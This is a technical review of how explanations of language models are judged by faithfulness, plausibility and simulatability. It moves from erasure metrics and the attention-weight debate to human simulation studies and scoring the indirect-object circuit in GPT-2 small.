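# Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability as tests of explanations of transformer language models

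## What do the three criteria mean, and what is a mechanistic explanation?

Researchers judge explanations of machine-learning models by their faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is true of the model. Simulatability is how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs on new inputs. The terms developed largely in work on classifiers, which sort a text into one of a few categories. The explanations in that work were mostly rationales, which are highlighted words or short written reasons. Current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and many explanations of them describe what happens inside the network.

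An explanation can meet one of the three criteria and fail another. Suppose a classifier of film reviews labels the sentence "The acting is great and I love the ending" as positive, and an explanation highlights "great" and "love". Almost anyone would find that plausible. But if "the" was the only article in the positive training reviews and "a" the only article in the negative ones, the classifier may have learned to go by the articles alone, and in that case the explanation is unfaithful. An explanation that highlighted "the" would be faithful, but most readers would take it for a bug. The unfaithful explanation can still do well on simulatability. As long as praise and "the" occur together, a reader who believes it will predict the classifier's label nearly every time, and will go wrong only on a sentence such as "A great film with a lovely ending", which the classifier would label negative.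 *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) describes tests in which researchers plant a cue like this on purpose, so that they know what a correct explanation would have to mention.

The usual source for the first two definitions is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds such classifiers. Jacovi and Goldberg took both definitions from earlier work and complained that many authors conflated the two criteria or did not say which one they were measuring. They worried about a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the program reached the forecast. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

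Lyu and colleagues describe two extreme cases. A printout of all the model's weights (the numbers set by training) would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but it would convince nobody. If people were asked which words would sway them, and their answers were presented as an explanation of the model, it would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model. Lyu and colleagues also point out that when an explanation looks odd, the oddity may come from the explanation or from the model, and we can't tell which from how the explanation looks.

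Simulatability was originally a property of the model itself. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) called a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but Lipton argued that human capacity is so limited that estimates can differ by only a few orders of magnitude. By this standard, a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. No large language model is simulatable in this sense, and no explanation could make it so.

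Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed tests of explanations. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, even when that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what change to the input would produce a different, specified output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reversed the second task so that it could be run at scale. The experimenters edited the input, and the participants predicted the model's new output. Lyu and colleagues use "simulatability" for the accuracy of such predictions, which researchers often report as the gain over predictions made without the explanation.

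### Jacovi and Goldberg's rules for a test of faithfulness

An explanation can help its users without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrated this with a hypothetical system that explains each prediction with a heat map, a colouring of the input that marks some words as more important than others. The system colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the predictions with sensible-looking heat maps and doubt the others, so they do better at their task than they would without the system. Yet every heat map marks tokens as highly relevant when they were chosen at random and had nothing to do with the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg granted that the case is extreme, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will have some of the same effect.

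The invented system would also do well on forward simulation. Coloured punctuation means that the model's output is wrong, and there are only two labels, so a user who has noticed this pattern and knows the right answer can predict the output every time. An explanation can therefore score high on simulatability and still be false throughout.

Jacovi and Goldberg proposed five guidelines. First, researchers should state which criterion they are testing. Second, they should not ask people to judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Such judgements measure plausibility. Third, they should not score explanations against gold labels, the answers that human annotators have marked as correct. These labels bring in people's beliefs about what the model ought to do, whereas a method has to explain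 the model's mistakes as well as its successes. Fourth, they should treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to be tested. Jacovi and Goldberg gave attention as a warning example. Many authors had read attention weights, the numbers by which some networks weight the words of their input, as a built-in explanation until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on that. Fifth, researchers should not treat better performance by users as evidence of faithfulness, for the reason the heat map shows.

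These rules exclude a lot but do not define a proper test. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness in the literature, so they looked for the assumptions behind existing tests. The most important, which they called the model assumption, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Researchers had based two kinds of test on it. In the first, an explanation method fails if it gives different explanations for two models whose outputs always match. In the second, an explanation fails if following it leads to a different output from the model's, so a test of simulatability can serve as a test of faithfulness.

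Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption with a counterexample. One sorting program may swap neighbouring items until the list is in order, while another splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them. Both return the same list for every input, but it would be strange to demand the same explanation of both. The objection applies to only half of the assumption. Equal outputs do not show equal reasoning, so the first test is unjustified and passing the second proves much less than it seems to. The second test can still refute an explanation, because an explanation that implies outputs the model does not give must be wrong somewhere.

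Two further assumptions concern inputs. The prediction assumption is that a model treats similar inputs alike if and only if its reasoning about them is similar. The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. It justifies testing a heat map by deleting the highlighted words, which is the idea behind the classical sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. Jacovi and Goldberg explicitly declined to endorse the linearity assumption.

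Finally, they argued that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so for some input it will differ from what the model does, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and thought it more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough. They suggested grading faithfulness by model and task, or by region of the input space, down to a single input, but left it to others to work out a formula. Grading by task, for example, might show that a method is faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

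No formula has become generally accepted since. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), still defines plausibility and faithfulness in nearly the same words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that most authors either define faithfulness informally or equate it with a particular test. That paper proposes its own definition for scores that rate the importance of parts. Such scores are faithful, relative to a chosen set of interventions and a tolerance, if they predict the effects of those interventions within the tolerance and if training has prepared the model for the altered states that the interventions produce. The second condition is hard to meet and is directly relevant to experiments inside a transformer.

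### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next as a running sum. Each position in the text has a vector called the residual stream, and each layer takes the total so far as input and adds its results to it.

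Most layers have two components: a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention heads operate in parallel and move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, transforms the information at those positions, and adds the weighted result to the residual stream. The MLP layer processes each position separately. It consists of many simple units called neurons, typically four times as many as there are numbers in the residual stream at each position. What a head or an MLP layer adds stays in the residual stream unless a later component cancels it.

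After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities for the next token. Researchers often look at the difference between two logits. For a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the logit difference might be the score for "Austin" minus the score for "Sacramento". It shows how strongly the model favours one answer over the other.

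The numbers that a part computes on a given input are its activations. They change with every prompt, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training. Reading information out of activations is not enough to explain an output, because a network can hold information that it does not use. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models encoded the tense and number of words although neither was relevant to the task. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to intervene in its computation and see whether the output changes.

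The commonest way of interfering is ablation: one replaces an activation with an uninformative value, such as zero, its average over many inputs, or the value it takes on some other input, and observes what happens to the output. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple version. Each head and each MLP layer gets a switch, ξ, that multiplies its output before the output enters the running sum:

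attention output of a layer = ξ₁ × (output of head 1) + ξ₂ × (output of head 2) + …

The model runs as usual when every switch is 1. Setting ξ₁ to 0 removes the first head at every position without changing the parameters. Later layers no longer receive the head's contribution, so their outputs change too, and the change in the logits includes these indirect effects. It can therefore differ greatly from the change produced by subtracting only the head's direct contribution from the logits. The later layers may also receive sums unlike any that occurred in training, a problem that the condition about prepared states is meant to rule out.

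### Explanations in terms of internal parts

A mechanistic explanation describes the model's internal parts and how they cause its output. Elhage and colleagues compare the search for one to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Their goal includes what Lipton called decomposability, which means that each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation, though nobody designed transformers to have this property.

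Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a stricter definition, with four conditions, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The explanation must concern the network itself, not the larger system of prompts and tools around it. It must refer to real things, not convenient fictions. It must trace a continuous chain of causes from input to output, so a correlation or a statement of purpose is not enough. It must also be falsifiable. The field has not adopted this proposal as a standard. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers share no formal definition of a mechanistic description and still rely heavily on evidence that people judge by eye.

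The term "mechanistic explanation" covers several kinds of explanation. A circuit is a subset of the model's parts and connections that is supposed to carry out one behaviour; *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) defines it as a minimal subgraph of the model's computation that executes a specific task. A feature graph shows how features affect one another and the output on a given prompt, where each feature is a direction in activation space meant to represent one concept. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues draw such graphs from a "replacement model", in which more readable components replace the MLP layers. A neuron label is a short phrase describing what the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron have in common. Longer texts can describe a whole activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente,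 Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from that description.

The older vocabulary applies to such texts with little change. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use Jacovi and Goldberg's terms directly. A description of an activation as "the model deciding to soften bad news" is highly plausible but could be unfaithful. The two language models could also develop a private code that rebuilds the activation perfectly but means nothing to a human reader. They also keep the idea of degrees, and would credit a description in proportion to the number of correct predictions it yields about the effects of altering the activation.

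The fit is less obvious with circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also closely match the model's activations layer by layer. The two sorting programs would be faithful explanations of each other by the behavioural standard but not by the explanatory one. A researcher who calls a circuit "faithful" may have tested only its outputs, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg used the word to describe how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning.

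Descriptive names can also mislead readers, a problem that predates circuits. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, discuss networks made of labelled modules, whose wiring diagram describes the computation exactly. Critics had still called the diagrams unfaithful because some modules did not do what their labels suggested. Jacovi and Goldberg found a similar problem in classifiers that first select some words and then predict from those words alone. The selection is faithful by construction, but the pattern of selected positions can help predict the answer even without the words themselves. On one set of film reviews, a second classifier that received only the pattern from one such system scored 69, where chance would give 50. This does not prove that the original classifier used the pattern, but it means readers cannot be sure that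 the selected words mattered for their meaning. Readers of a circuit diagram whose heads have descriptive names likewise have no guarantee that the heads do what the names suggest.

A highlighted sentence is always short enough to read, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a faithful circuit can be too large for anyone to understand. People also have no prior sense of what a given attention head should do, as they do for the words of a film review, so it is unclear what they would be reacting to if they found a circuit convincing. The criteria were written for highlighted words and rationales, and it is an open question whether they still test the right thing when the claim is about a head, a feature or a vector of activations.

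## How were the criteria tested before circuits?

By 2020, researchers could score explanations made of highlighted words on all three criteria. A program could compute the faithfulness and plausibility scores, but measuring simulatability required experiments with people.

### Scores computed by erasing words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support the right answer. The tasks range from judging film reviews to reading reports of clinical trials. To test faithfulness, they erase part of the input and run the model again. If p is the probability that the model gives to the label it chose for the full text, the two scores are:

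comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone)

Suppose a classifier gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the review "A warm, funny film with a slow start", and an explanation highlights "warm" and "funny". The probability is 0.30 without those two words and 0.85 with only those two words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both are good results, because comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. Confusingly, a low sufficiency score means that the words do suffice. Either score is negative if removing words raises the probability of the label.

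We need both scores because a text often contains more evidence than the model requires. An explanation highlighting only "funny" might do well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, since "warm" would remain after "funny" was deleted. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) applies this reasoning to English explanations for texts in other languages. If the cited words support the label better on their own but matter less when removed, the paper treats them as a neat summary rather than the evidence the model depended on.

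Many methods give every word an importance score instead of selecting a few words. To test these methods, DeYoung and colleagues erase the top-ranked words or keep only those words, at five cut-offs from 1% to 50% of the text, and average the results.

They measure plausibility by overlap with the words that people marked. If people had marked "warm, funny film" in the example, the explanation would have highlighted two of the three words and no others, giving an F1 score of 0.8. F1 combines the share of highlighted words that people marked with the share of marked words that the explanation highlighted. Methods that rank all the words score higher when the marked words are nearer the top.

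DeYoung and colleagues compared three ways of ranking words in the same classifiers. One used attention weights, and another used gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in each word's vector. The third, LIME, erases random words many times and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's answers. Attention had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three on all seven datasets, but it agreed best with the human marks on five of them. So the ranking closest to the human marks was usually not the one that best predicted the effect of erasing words. On film reviews, attention scored 0.42 for agreement and 0.13 for comprehensiveness, while LIME scored 0.28 and 0.19. On one dataset of sentence pairs, attention did worse on sufficiency than a random ranking, at 0.58 against 0.49.

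LIME's good results are less impressive than they look, because LIME finds important words by erasing words, and the score tests them the same way. DeYoung and colleagues also exempted select-then-classify systems from the faithfulness test because they considered them faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg's result on the pattern of selected positions is a reason to doubt that.

DeYoung and colleagues called their metrics a starting point and the measurement of faithfulness an open question, but *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, describes the metrics as widely adopted. Their definitions vary between papers, so sufficiency scores can't be compared without checking the formula. *Lost in Interpretation* reports sufficiency so that higher is better. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) ignores probabilities and counts how often the predicted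 label changes. By that method, the explanation in the example with two labels would get the full mark of 1 on both scores, because the fall from 0.90 to 0.30 flips the label and the fall to 0.85 does not. Related scores can also conflict. One measure is based on how many tokens must be removed before the decision flips, and according to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, the explanations that do best on it may have the worst sufficiency.

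### The dispute over attention weights

With attention weights, researchers first applied these standards to something inside the network. The networks were mostly not transformers. As Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out, the debate mostly concerned BiLSTMs, which process a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer gives each hidden state h a weight α. The weights add up to 1, and the classifier chooses its label from the weighted sum:

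α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + α₃h₃ + …

A heat map that colours each word by its attention weight can be offered as an explanation of a model's prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if such a heat map were faithful, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested this on classification, question answering and inference between sentences.

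For the first test, Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, attention's average τ was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leaving words out. On newsgroup posts, the average was never above 0.14. On every dataset but one, gradients and leaving words out agreed better with each other than with attention. Jain and Wallace thought that consistent disagreement with both measures should worry anyone who relied on attention, though they did not regard either measure as the truth.

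For the second test they kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. First they shuffled the weights at random. Then, separately for each text, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output almost unchanged (within 0.01 for classification). In one negative film review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste". The search found weights concentrated on "was" that kept the output at 0.01, a confident "negative". Shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Hospital records showing that the patient had diabetes were an exception. A few words usually indicated the diagnosis, and moving attention off them did change the prediction.

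Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent layer caused the low agreement between attention and gradients. By the time the network applies attention, the hidden state for "waste" may contain information from every other word in the review, so the weight on that state is not simply a weight on the word. In a simpler network without a recurrent layer, agreement on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

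Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first test convincing but objected to the second. They argued that attention weights depend on the rest of the network, which computes them with parameters learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace had replaced these weights with numbers that no trained model had been shown to produce. They also argued that the existence of another explanation does not make the original one false. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces 179 weighted states to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result.

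They proposed four tests. The simplest was to give all words equal weight and see whether the classifier got worse. On two sets of news texts, F1 barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They argued that if a model does not need its attention layer, we can learn nothing about attention in general from experiments on that layer, and they dropped both datasets. They also retrained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from that alone. On the diabetes records without a diagnosis, the weights varied a great deal, which made the differences found by Jain and Wallace's search less striking.

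In the third test, they trained a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours, and supplied the attention weights from outside. On film reviews, it reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights. In the fourth test, a stricter version of the search, they trained a new model to copy the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. This worked on film reviews, where the predictions differed by 0.014 on average and the attention weights by 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. But the weights were less extreme than those from Jain and Wallace's search, and the simpler network's F1 fell to 0.700 when it used weights from a model trained this way.

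Neither Jain and Wallace nor Wiegreffe and Pinter proved their case. Jain and Wallace relied on exclusivity, the assumption that an explanation fails if a very different one fits the output equally well. They granted that several explanations might be right at once and that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter assumed that a fair alternative has to come from a trained model. Their fourth test therefore depends on the model assumption and shares its weakness. A new model that reaches the same labels by a different route should have different attention weights if those weights are faithful. The simpler network shows that the original weights contain useful information about which words matter for the task, but not that the original model used that information.

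Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights count as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They thought earlier work on plausible explanations was unaffected, but that anyone hoping to find the one true explanation in attention weights should hesitate.

The choice of tasks probably influenced the results. Bastings and Filippova cite work showing that random attention weights barely affect text classification, whereas equal weights badly damage a translation system. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports a failed attempt to train adversarial models with different attention for question answering and sentence inference. Bastings and Filippova thought the debate had missed the obvious point that there are methods designed to find out which input words mattered.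 These methods usually take account of the whole computation, while attention weights describe one step of it. They still considered the role of attention inside a model worth studying. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, see the dispute as one reason researchers moved from looking at attention patterns to ablating whole heads.

### Do explanations help people predict a model?

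Unlike these experiments, *Evaluating Explainable AI* involved people trying to use explanations. Hase and Bansal ran the forward and counterfactual tests with 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. The students predicted the outputs of two classifiers, one that judged sentences from film reviews and one that used tables of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

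They compared five kinds of explanation. LIME listed the most important features with their weights. Anchor gave a rule that nearly always leads to the same label, such as that the input contains a certain word. A prototype explanation showed the most similar known example. A decision-boundary explanation showed step by step how to change the input until the label flipped. The fifth kind combined the other four.

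In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. The new inputs came without explanations, because an explanation can reveal the model's output. In the counterfactual test, students predicted the output for each edited input twice, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Hase and Bansal made sure the model was wrong as often as it was right, so students could not succeed by simply giving the correct answer.

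Before seeing explanations, the students' predictions were correct about 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on the income data. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with explanations, along with 95% confidence intervals. The first two result columns group the predictions by type of data, and the last two group the same predictions by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
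|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the twenty results, LIME on the income data and prototypes in the counterfactual test, are clearly above zero. Even these may be due to chance, since about one result in twenty would pass the usual threshold if no explanation had any effect. But the intervals are so wide that the study could easily have missed gains of several points. It is therefore better evidence that large benefits are rare than that explanations are useless.

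The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict whether the student then got the counterfactual question right. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for the income data was almost the same. The combined explanations were among the best rated in both domains but did not clearly improve accuracy. Hase and Bansal noted that they had not shown that ratings and usefulness are unrelated. Still, the result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against asking people to judge faithfulness. It also gives reason to doubt people's judgments of simulatability, since they may not know which explanations help them predict the system's output.

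In one of the failures, Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as its rule for why the model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edited sentence began "A teary film", and the model labelled it negative. The rule only covers sentences that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help with the edited one. Across all the explanations, 7 of 13 answers to this question were right.

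Sixteen examples may be too few to learn from, and some students said they had trouble remembering what they had seen. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) therefore let 173 online participants experiment with classifiers of genuine and fake hotel reviews. During training, participants could edit a review and see the prediction and the highlighted words change as they typed. None of the explanations significantly improved their predictions of the classifiers' outputs, even for a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word. Participants predicted that model's output correctly 53% of the time without explanations and 55% of the time with its actual weights.

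Some explanations did help with another task, editing a review to make the classifier less confident. For a classifier based on BERT, an early transformer, participants without explanations flipped 12% of the predictions in the test phase. Those who had seen highlights and a list of telling words during training flipped 32%, although the highlights and words came from a simpler model trained to imitate the classifier. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations and use them without knowing how the model weighs everything together. If so, an explanation can fail a simulation test and still have taught people something. Studies with people are also slow and expensive, and researchers now often use language models as simulators instead.

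### Unnatural inputs and inflated scores

Erasing words can create inputs unlike those the model was trained on, such as a film review that reads only "warm funny". If the probability falls after a deletion, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unusual input that remains, an argument that Bastings and Filippova trace to Hooker and colleagues. The same ambiguity affects comprehensiveness, sufficiency and every explanation method that erases words. Hase and Bansal's edited reviews had a similar problem because they could contain unnatural phrases, such as "vibrant with devoid events".

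Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought this argument needed repair. They said that, for a given trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the probability to fall, but the model's response to the altered text may have little to do with anything it learned. They imagined training BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then testing an explanation by replacing the word with a special mask token. The score now depends on the label the model gives to the mask, which never appeared in the training data. That label comes largely from the random starting values and the designer's choices, but readers will take the score as information about what the model learned.

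Their remedy was to add a copy of each training text with most of its words erased at random, so that the model learns to handle such inputs. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. The remedy suits a model that has yet to be trained. Retraining a model already in use produces a different model, and an explanation of the new one may not be true of the old one. Ablating parts of a transformer raises the same difficulty.

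Because the scores depend on unnatural inputs, they can also be raised on purpose. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built a wrapper around an ordinary classifier, with a second network trained to recognise whether a text is complete, contains only the highlighted words, or has had them removed. The wrapper passes complete texts to the original classifier. It assigns the original label a probability of 1 if only the highlighted words are present, and 0 if they have been removed.

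In the example of the warm, funny film, the wrapped classifier would still give 0.90 for the full review and highlight the same words, but comprehensiveness would rise from 0.60 to 0.90 and sufficiency would improve from 0.05 to −0.10. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so in their tables −0.10 would appear as +0.10, and higher is better. With that convention, the probability for the full text cancels out when the two scores are added. The sum is the probability for the highlighted words alone minus the probability for the text without them, so it cannot exceed 1. It is 0.55 for the original classifier and 1 for the wrapped one.

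The second network made some mistakes in the experiments, but the effect was still large. For attention-based explanations of film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 while the classifier's F1 stayed at 92.4. Sufficiency changed little, from −0.11 to −0.09, because the classifier was already confident on the highlighted words alone. Even randomly chosen words had a comprehensiveness of 0.65 with the wrapper, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it.

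Such a wrapper shows that the scores can change a great deal while the model treats every real review exactly as before. It does not prove that published scores are inflated, since no honest researcher would build one. Hsia and colleagues concluded that the metrics are unfit as a benchmark because someone could optimize for them without producing better explanations.

Hsia and colleagues were just as successful against EVAL-X, a test designed to avoid unnatural inputs. EVAL-X trains a separate evaluator on texts with words masked at random, then checks whether it can recover the right label from the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues took the classifier's label and highlighted the words in each review that were most typical of that label in the training data, using no other information from the classifier. With ten words highlighted per review, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time,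 close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to pass the test.

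## What does faithfulness mean when the explanation is a circuit?

Researchers can test an explanation that highlights input words by erasing text. To test a circuit, which is part of the model itself, they ablate everything outside it and check whether the output stays the same. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into three scores, named faithfulness, completeness and minimality. It applied them to a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Later researchers have kept the names but often changed the formulas.

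### A circuit for choosing between two names

The task, indirect object identification, is to finish a sentence with the right name. The opening "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" calls for "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of them. The logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other.

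A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. According to Wang and colleagues, 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out this simple procedure. They found the heads by working backwards from the output. At each step they replaced what a head passes to a later component with what that head would pass on in a sentence with random names, and looked for the heads where this changed the logit difference most. The heads fall into seven groups.

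| Heads | Number | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is repeated |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to that word and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the last word and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
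| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over from the name movers when those are ablated |

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues ablated all the other heads. Setting these heads' outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones. The researchers therefore replaced each output with its mean over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". This mean preserves the sentence's grammar but not the information about which name is repeated. A mean over the original sentences would still have included the information that some name is repeated, which the circuit is supposed to detect without the other heads.

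These tests ablated only attention heads and left all the MLP layers running. The model can't do the task without those layers. Ablating all of them except the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The scores therefore show whether these 26 heads are enough when the other heads are ablated and the rest of the network is intact.

### Three scores and a model with two routes

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C runs, and F(M) the average for the whole model M. If K is a set of heads, C \ K is the circuit with those heads ablated too, and M \ K is the model with only those heads ablated. The three criteria are:

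faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small

completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every subset K of C

minimality: for every head v in C, there is a set K of other heads in C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large

A faithful circuit performs about as well as the full model on the task. A complete circuit also performs about as well as the model when we ablate the same heads in both, whichever of the circuit's heads we choose. In a minimal circuit, removing any head affects performance, at least once some of the other heads have been removed.

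A circuit can be faithful and still leave out part of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two routes to the right answer, and either one alone, or both together, gives a logit difference of 4. With neither route, the difference is 0. A researcher finds route 1 and presents it as the circuit. F(M) and F(C) are both 4, so the faithfulness gap is 0 even though the circuit omits route 2. If the researcher then ablates route 1 in both the model and the circuit, the circuit drops to 0 while the model still reaches 4 by route 2. The incompleteness score is therefore |0 − 4| = 4. A circuit that includes both routes scores 0 for every choice of K.

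The same example shows why the definition of minimality includes the set K. Suppose each route fails if any of its heads is missing. If we ablate one head of route 1 and leave route 2 intact, the logit difference stays at 4. Every head would look superfluous if we tested it this way. If we first ablate route 2, which serves as K, removing the same head lowers the difference from 4 to 0.

### How the 26 heads scored

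The circuit's average logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the model's performance. The score is the difference between these two averages, so a circuit whose logit difference is too high on some sentences and too low on others can still score near 0. Other researchers have since re-scored this circuit with other ablations.

GPT-2 small has something like the second route. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now raised the logit of the right name. Using an arbitrary cut-off, Wang and colleagues added eight of these heads to the circuit as backup name movers. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two others attend equally to both names, and two attend mostly to the subject. Wang and colleagues guessed that the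 compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of the network, but they did not test this.

Backup heads also make it hard to say which heads matter most. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of each group of heads with their values on an altered prompt and measured the loss. The backups seemed far more important than the name movers, at 0.74 against 0.14, because the backups compensated for the name movers when those were replaced. When the researchers also held samples of later components at their normal values, so that these could not compensate, the name movers scored higher than the backups, at 1.16 against 0.60.

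Wang and colleagues could not run the full test of completeness, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. They first tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and the incompleteness scores were small. Then they built up subsets one head at a time, choosing heads to make the score as large as possible. It reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's whole logit difference. One subset from this search consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Removing some small sets of heads therefore affects the circuit and the model very differently, so GPT-2 small must use more than these 26 heads. The worst subsets mix heads from several groups, so the researchers could not tell from them what the circuit was missing.

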